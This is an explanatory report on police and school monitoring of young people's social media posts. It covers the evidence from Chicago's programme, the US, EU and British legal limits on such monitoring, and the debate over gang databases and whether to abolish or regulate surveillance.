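In the 2015–16 school year, Chicago's public schools began a programme that used social media to offer help rather than make arrests. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Connect and Redirect to Respect* (2019) evaluates the programme.

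Analysts for the school district searched public posts for signs that a student was provoking a conflict, involved with a gang or showing off a weapon. A school safety manager then met the student and could arrange mentoring or other support. If there was a weapon or an immediate danger, a special police team also got involved. Its officers told students that they weren't in trouble. The officers didn't use these conversations to prosecute anyone, but they could bring in other officers to investigate.

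The Crime Lab chose many of the participating schools at random, but the district picked nine of the first 16 itself. The researchers compared all the students at participating high schools with all those at similar schools:

| Time since the programme began | Students shot per 1,000, participating schools | Students shot per 1,000, comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Two years | 5.9 | 8.3 |
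| Three years | 11.9 | 17.0 |

After two and three years, students at participating schools were about 30 percent less likely to have been shot. This is promising, but neither result is statistically significant. If the programme had no effect, gaps this large would appear about 13 or 14 percent of the time. The figures also seem to be running totals, so the third-year result partly repeats the second-year result and adds less evidence than a separate result would.

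The estimated effect is remarkably large for the number of students involved. Analysts referred 349 students because of their posts, or about 13 in every 1,000 at participating schools. If the programme prevented 2.4 students in every 1,000 from being shot within two years, one fewer student was shot for every five or six referred. The ratio would be less extreme for high schools alone, where analysts found more relevant posts, and calming one dispute can protect several people. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 30 percent.

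The evidence for fewer suspensions is stronger. Out-of-school suspensions were 58 percent lower after two years, and students attended school for about four more days a year. But one aim of the programme was to give staff an alternative to suspending students, so some of the drop may not reflect better behaviour. Fewer suspensions would also raise attendance automatically. Arrests didn't change noticeably.

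The study also doesn't compare monitoring with no monitoring. Three-quarters of the staff interviewed said their schools already checked social media informally. Participating schools got both specialist analysts and organised support, so the support might have worked just as well if teachers, rather than analysts, had referred the students.

### Does this widen the net?

Critics could object that the programme extended police-style monitoring to thousands of schoolchildren. Of the students referred because of their posts, 85 percent were Black, compared with 78 percent of those referred in other ways and 47 percent of students with no referral.

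Forty-two percent of these students had been arrested before, compared with 27 percent of students referred in other ways and 5 percent of those with no referral. So the analysts weren't choosing students at random, and previous trouble may explain some of the racial gap. But police already knew many of these students, and this weakens the argument that monitoring is needed to find those whom adults have missed.

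Arrests didn't noticeably rise, which is reassuring. But the researchers didn't measure whether a referral led police to keep a record on a student, or how often analysts misread a song or a joke. A school does little harm by offering a student mentoring because of a misunderstood lyric, but the same mistake could affect the student for years if it reaches the police.

Police at the symposium on which Abt and colleagues based their paper said monitoring social media could improve investigations, but they also warned about drawing in too many people and about the lack of national standards.

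### Outreach workers online

Outreach workers can watch far fewer people. Lorenzo Sanders, who works for Peace for DC in Washington, checks the pages of the two most active high-risk men in his area every day and works in the neighbourhood in person. In New York, the Citizens Crime Commission promotes "E-Responders", violence prevention workers trained to spot and respond to risky behaviour online, including when the person is grieving. Others, called Peace Guards, look for conflicts on gaming platforms such as Roblox and Fortnite.

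This approach fits what researchers found in Chicago, where aggressive tweets often followed expressions of grief. An outreach worker who knows both sides can ask what a post meant and perhaps persuade someone to delete it, without creating a police record. But outreach workers have no standard method for this, and Abt and colleagues note that little has been written about how community groups handle online conflicts. They also say platforms undermine the work by promoting provocative posts.

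The evidence for outreach in general is better. In *Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?*, Avram, Koepcke and colleagues (2024), who worked on the New York City Council's data team, linked Cure Violence, a well-known outreach model, to a 14 percent reduction in shootings. That doesn't show that adding social media would improve the result. The 14 percent figure also can't be compared directly with the one-third reduction after gang raids, because the two studies covered different areas and the effect of the raids faded.

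### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would change only whether people monitor posts and who acts on them. A city could randomly assign neighbourhoods with similar levels of violence to three groups:

| Group | Routine monitoring | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nobody |
| 2 | Yes | Outreach workers |
| 3 | Yes | Police |

All three groups would keep their usual police and outreach services, and police in every group would still act on specific threats that someone reported. The first group would need as many extra staff hours as the others, spent on work that does not involve social media. Otherwise, the effect of extra staff could be mistaken for the effect of monitoring.

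Researchers should count shootings from hospital records and emergency calls rather than from arrests. They should also count how many people outreach workers and police each watched, stopped or added to a gang list. If both groups prevented the same number of shootings, but police added 500 more teenagers to a gang list, the city would have a good reason to send the information to outreach workers.

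Such a test would have to be large. If the three groups shared New York's 688 shootings equally, a one-year trial could at best reliably detect only reductions of about a quarter or more. It would almost certainly miss a 5 percent reduction, which across New York would mean about 34 fewer shootings a year. Shootings also come in clusters, as one leads to another, so the test would probably need several years or several cities.

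## What do laws and city rules allow, and which limits have worked?

American police can usually read public posts without a warrant, and the law does little to limit how many they read. British police need permission for some of the same work, and the European Union bans one narrow kind of AI prediction. The limits that had the most effect gave someone outside the police the power to inspect records or order a change. Rules that only required police to publish a policy achieved less.

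### Why police can read public posts without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Under *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged phone booth, police generally conduct a search when they intrude on something a person wants to keep private and society accepts that wish as reasonable. They then usually need a warrant, which a judge can issue only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A person who posts a photograph publicly online can hardly expect it to be private from the police.

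Limiting a post to friends protects it less than many teenagers probably assume. Courts have long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener works for the police. In *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against a man who had accepted a Snapchat friend request from an undercover officer without checking who it was. Private messages have more protection, and police generally need a warrant to get them from a platform.

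### Does reading thousands of posts change the answer?

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they got at least a week of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company. He had made many of those journeys in public, but the Court reasoned that people don't expect police to secretly record all their movements, because until recently police couldn't.

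Some lawyers apply this argument to social media. Five years of a teenager's posts, tags and "likes" might reveal their religion, illnesses, relationships and closest friends, although a single post about a funeral reveals little. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, because many harmless pieces form a revealing picture. Software can collect all this in minutes, including posts from long before police suspected anything. A federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* in 2021 when it ruled against Baltimore's police, who had photographed most of the city from aeroplanes and could reconstruct people's movements.

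However, people choose to publish their posts, unlike their phone company's location records. This difference is harder to ignore after the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its records for phones near the bank. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine, then three, and received the names of those three. On 29 June the Court held that this was a search, even though it covered only about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements.

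The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The Court answered that phone users don't really share their location in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see it. That reasoning helps people whose apps track them in the background, but not people who post publicly, since they usually do want others to see their posts.

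The Court also refused to make protection depend on how much information police obtain. This helped Chatrie, but it could weaken the mosaic theory, which depends on quantity. If reading one public post isn't a search, the government can now argue that reading 10,000 isn't one either. Supporters of the theory can reply that the Court reaffirmed *Carpenter*. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, takes the ruling to mean that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy even in public. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision a modest expansion of *Carpenter*. That seems right, and there is still no Supreme Court ruling that requires a warrant for bulk collection of public posts.

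*Chatrie* matters more for data that social media companies hold privately than for public posts. Police have served geofence warrants on companies including Snapchat. If Boston police made Snapchat identify everyone near a shooting, that would now almost certainly be a search, but looking at public Snapchat posts from the same area probably wouldn't be. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the University of North Carolina, notes that it's still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid. Chatrie himself probably won't benefit from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

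### What speech and discrimination claims must prove

People who stop posting because police might be watching usually can't sue over it. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the Vietnam War challenged the army's surveillance of political activity. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that feeling silenced wasn't enough and that the challengers had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. This is hard to show when police watch people secretly, and the requirement helps explain why the men suing New York over its gang database describe particular stops and arrests.

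Someone who gets past this stage must usually show that officials acted against them because of lawful speech. Police may use speech as evidence of a crime, so reading a suspect's posts about a shooting carries fairly little legal risk. It is riskier for an officer to watch a lawyer because of her tweets about Black Lives Matter.

Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), discrimination claims under the Constitution's equal protection clause have required proof of intent, not just proof that a policy affects one race more than another. So the fact that 99 percent of the people in New York's database were Black or Hispanic can support a claim but isn't sufficient by itself.

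Police can discriminate intentionally without hating the people they target. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court let Muslims in New Jersey sue over the New York police's surveillance of their mosques, shops and student groups after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court explained that if police chose people because of their religion, that was intentional discrimination even if officers sincerely wanted to prevent terrorism. By the same reasoning, an officer who follows teenagers online because they are Black can't defend this by saying he only wanted to stop shootings. Proving why he followed them is difficult, so it matters that the *Dilworth* ruling in Massachusetts gives defendants easier access to police records.

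### The unions' case against federal monitoring

A current lawsuit tests how people can challenge surveillance that they can't fully see. In October 2025, three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two immigration agencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helps represent them. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for views it dislikes in the posts of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country, and threatens to punish them through immigration law.

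The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* lists claims under the First Amendment and the law that governs federal agencies. One claim concerns people already in the United States who reapply for a visa. The unions say the government makes them open their profiles to the public and counts a refusal against them. If so, the government is doing more than reading posts that people chose to make public.

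The government asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused because he found that the unions could sue both for harm to themselves and on behalf of their members. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling. The ruling didn't decide whether the surveillance programme works as the unions allege or whether it's illegal.

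The decision still shows how plaintiffs can get past *Laird*. The unions say that their members have gone silent, making it harder to organise, which is a more concrete harm than one person's unease. They also allege a threat of deportation as well as surveillance. A residents' association could try a similar argument against city police, but it would probably need members who had changed their behaviour because of a credible threat, such as repeated stops of people on a gang list.

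Other courts have also examined federal action against people for their views. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that in July 2026 a judge in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked a State Department policy, finding it likely that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and work on content moderation. These cases are about political opinions, though, and police who say they are looking for guns have an easier argument.

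### The federal rule on intelligence files

The American rule that comes closest to regulating gang lists is 28 CFR Part 23. It covers criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal money, mainly those that agencies share. An agency may keep intelligence on someone only if it reasonably suspects that person of involvement in a crime and the information is relevant to that crime. It may not store information about political, religious or social views or associations unless the information relates directly to the suspected crime. It must also delete an entry within five years unless it reviews the entry and finds that it still qualifies.

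Under this rule, sending a gang member a "Happy Birthday" message should never be enough to justify a database entry. But the rule allows entries based on suspicion of involvement in a criminal "enterprise", so police who consider a gang a criminal enterprise may treat membership as sufficient. Whether the entry is justified then depends on how they decided that someone was a member. A city's own database can also be entirely exempt from the rule if the city pays for it and doesn't share it.

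The police forces that ran CalGang, California's shared gang database, said they followed Part 23, but nobody enforced it. In 2016 the state auditor found 42 people who, according to their records, were added before their first birthday, 28 of them for admitting to gang membership. These were presumably typing errors, but no reviewer had caught them. More than 600 entries had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, some over a century away. At the four agencies the auditor checked, police couldn't support 23 percent of the grounds they had recorded for listing people.

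California responded with stronger rules. Police must now generally notify people before listing them, and those people can challenge the decision, first with the police and then in court. Notification can help expose errors because the person being listed is the most likely to notice them.

### What the European Union bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. For example, a company in Paris could not legally sell police a program that rates every account holder's risk of committing robbery from their slang, music, neighbourhood and friends, and police could not legally use it.

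Much social media monitoring falls outside the ban. An officer who reads posts by hand isn't using AI, and keyword alerts and maps of who knows whom don't predict whether a person will offend. Forecasts about places usually fall outside the ban too. So does software that supports a human assessment "based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", such as a video of a suspect with a stolen car.

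The word "solely" creates the largest gap in the ban. A vendor could combine a teenager's profile with one fact, such as an old arrest, and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. Regulators could reject this argument if the fact is unrelated to the predicted crime, but they would need to know how the program works. It's also unclear how the ban applies to a classifier that labels someone a gang member without predicting an offence. If police use that label to decide who is likely to shoot someone, it differs from a prediction mostly in wording.

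The Act treats many other police uses as high risk and requires testing, records and human oversight for them. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, without changing the Article 5 ban, and lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. The Act doesn't bind police in New York, and Britain has left the EU, so it doesn't bind police in London either.

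### The British position

British police must follow data protection law even when they collect public posts. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, they need a specific and lawful purpose for keeping the information and may not keep it longer than necessary. They must also distinguish suspects from victims where possible, which London's police failed to do on their gang matrix. Information that reveals someone's race or religion has extra protection. A 2025 law relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions but kept stricter rules for those that use this sensitive data.

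The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different racial groups, and failing to check for bias can itself be unlawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court didn't require proof that it was. In American law, by contrast, a lack of data about bias mostly helps the police.

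The two countries also treat hidden monitoring differently:

| What an officer does | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at a public profile once | No warrant | Usually no special permission |
| Secretly follows a public account for months | No warrant under current case law | Often needs a senior officer's permission |
| Sends a friend request from a fake account | Usually no warrant | Depends on what the officer plans to do |
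| Builds a relationship through that account | Usually no warrant | Needs permission as an undercover operation |

A senior British officer can approve monitoring only if they consider it necessary and proportionate, and independent inspectors can check the decision later. This creates a record of why police chose someone, which Boston's prosecutors couldn't supply for Dilworth. But in most cases one police officer asks another for permission, and people who never learn they were monitored can't easily object. London's police also ran the matrix for years under most of these laws. The rules were good but didn't prevent a bad list, and mainly helped the regulator and campaigners to challenge it.

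### What New York's disclosure law changed

New York City passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020. The act requires the police department to publish policies for its surveillance tools and consider public comments on them. The inspector general checks whether the police follow these policies, but the act doesn't let the city council veto a tool.

The first policies weren't very informative, and in 2022 the inspector general criticised them for using general language and grouping different technologies together. The council amended the law in 2025 to get more detail about individual tools, and the department issued revised policies in February 2026. The revised policies name the companies behind several products, which helps researchers and journalists. For instance, the NYPD identifies SoundThinking as the developer of its gang database.

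The gang database policy also lets police share the information widely. Housing officials and employers who run background checks can't receive it. But police can give it to other law enforcement agencies, which the policy doesn't name, and even to community leaders or the news media to address "a community concern". Police can also disclose identifying information if the department's privacy officer agrees and doing so furthers the department's "purpose or mission", which could cover a great deal.

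Officers do not need a court's permission to use the database. The system records each search, but the commander of the officer's own unit checks for misuse, and a commander who tolerates careless searches is unlikely to be good at finding them.

The law has made it easier to see what the police may do, but it has not limited it much. Boston has a stronger law, which requires the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The council voted to block two monitoring tools, but the police kept using them. A veto is useful only if someone enforces it, for example by withholding funding.

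### Audits and platform bans

Outside inspections have had clearer results in New York. After the inspector general's 2023 report, the police stopped using the looser set of grounds for listing people. In 2025, the inspectors' requests for records led the department to find and remove thousands of outdated entries.

These inspections worked better than the published policies because the inspectors read individual files. Only the files show whether a required review, such as one due every two years, took place. But the inspectors can only recommend changes, so these gains still depended on the police agreeing to them.

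The platforms could act faster. When Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia and banned the use of their data feeds for surveillance, they ended a convenient way to watch whole neighbourhoods. The bans did less against scraping and fake accounts. In 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, alleging that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from some 600,000 Facebook users. Platforms can close accounts and sue vendors, but they can't stop a city from hiring those vendors, and the NYPD still lists Voyager Labs among its suppliers.

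The platforms' bans probably reduced monitoring for a while, though nobody has measured by how much. Some critics overstate how completely vendors got round them. *Recommendations to End 21st Century Online "Stop and Frisk" Policing* (2021), an Annenberg School for Communication memo by Desmond Patton and two colleagues, suggests that 500 police agencies turned to companies such as Geofeedia after the platforms acted, but Geofeedia claimed those 500 clients before it lost its access.

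### Cities that gave up their gang databases

Chicago gave up its gang database after repeated criticism from the city's inspector general. In 2019 the inspector general reported that police had labelled 134,242 people as gang members when arresting them. About 95 percent were Black or Latino, and for more than 15,000 people the police had recorded neither a specific gang nor a reason. Outside agencies could search the data, and immigration agencies had done so about 32,000 times in ten years.

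The police promised a better system with stricter rules and an appeal process. Two years later the inspector general found that they had made little progress. In September 2023 a civilian commission with the power to set police policy voted to end the gang database, including the planned replacement. The inspector general had exposed the problems, but ending the project required a body that could give the police orders.

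Other forces have given up their gang lists too. Portland, Oregon, stopped labelling people as gang members in 2017. Los Angeles police stopped using CalGang, California's statewide gang database, in 2020, after officers came under investigation for allegedly inventing admissions of gang membership. The state's attorney general then blocked other forces from using the Los Angeles entries, which made up roughly a quarter of the database.

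Homicides fell by about a third in Chicago between 2023 and 2025 and more than doubled in Portland between 2019 and 2022. They moved in the same direction nationally in both periods, so neither change is strong evidence of how a gang list affects violence. Chicago's decline shows that a large city can reduce killings substantially without a central gang database, though a good one might still have helped.

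Closing a database doesn't erase labels from old arrest reports or other agencies' copies. To stop those labels from affecting people, a city would have to find them and forbid officers to rely on them. It could then check new reports for signs that officers still do.

### The case for abolition

Patton and his colleagues want "the end of online police surveillance of Black and Brown youth". They see it as stop-and-frisk without the legal protection people have in the street. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop a teenager, but needs none to identify and watch the same teenager online under a false name. In their view, the monitoring does little to stop crime and mostly turns young Black people into suspects. They also want to ban police from using fake accounts, ban conspiracy charges based on social media surveillance, and clear people whom courts have punished because of that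 surveillance.

Other opponents of gang lists add that better paperwork can't fix a list whose basic purpose is to record people whom police don't have to suspect of any crime. New York's history gives them some support, since police there failed for years to follow their own rules and each round of inspection found new problems.

Some of the memo's proposals are more moderate than its aim. It mainly recommends ending surveillance that only police interpret, and it would have community members read posts before officers act. This could prevent mistakes like confusing a lyric with a confession. But it might be too slow for a live video of armed men on their way to a shooting, and it could make the reviewers look like informants. The proposal to clear everyone punished because of monitoring goes too far, since it would include people whose posts led police to a loaded gun.

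The memo also suggests that information from social media should expire and that police should tell people they were in the files. A city could try this without settling the larger argument.

### The case for regulated use

Supporters of regulation argue that police should be able to use social media posts as they use other evidence. The Brennan Center accepts that a specific and credible threat can justify an investigation by itself, and that agents with a properly opened case may reasonably monitor a suspect's posts. It would also allow narrow monitoring to prepare for public events if less intrusive methods would not work.

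The center is much more critical of searching widely for signs of trouble. It cites a 2021 review in which the Department of Homeland Security's own lawyers examined intelligence work during the Portland protests of summer 2020. The review found that agents trying to predict threats often collected "information of limited value", including memes, exaggeration and lawful political speech. Not collecting such material would save police time as well as protect privacy.

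Police and some criminologists, such as Anthony Braga, would allow more monitoring. They think officers need to know which gangs are fighting and who belongs to them, even before they suspect anyone of a specific crime. Otherwise, Braga argues, police may treat every young man in the neighbourhood as a suspect. They disagree with the Brennan Center and the abolitionists mainly about this early monitoring, since few people object to police acting on a credible threat.

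Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to ban any police force that receives federal money from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' posts. It argues that such analysis flags people for their opinions instead of their actions, and that both sides of politics have reason to worry. In 2021, for example, a US Postal Service programme used AI tools to follow right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns. The ban would be fairly easy to explain, but it would not cover gang lists, fake accounts or manual searches. Congress would also have to define a "whole population", or a police force could claim that it was only scanning one housing project.
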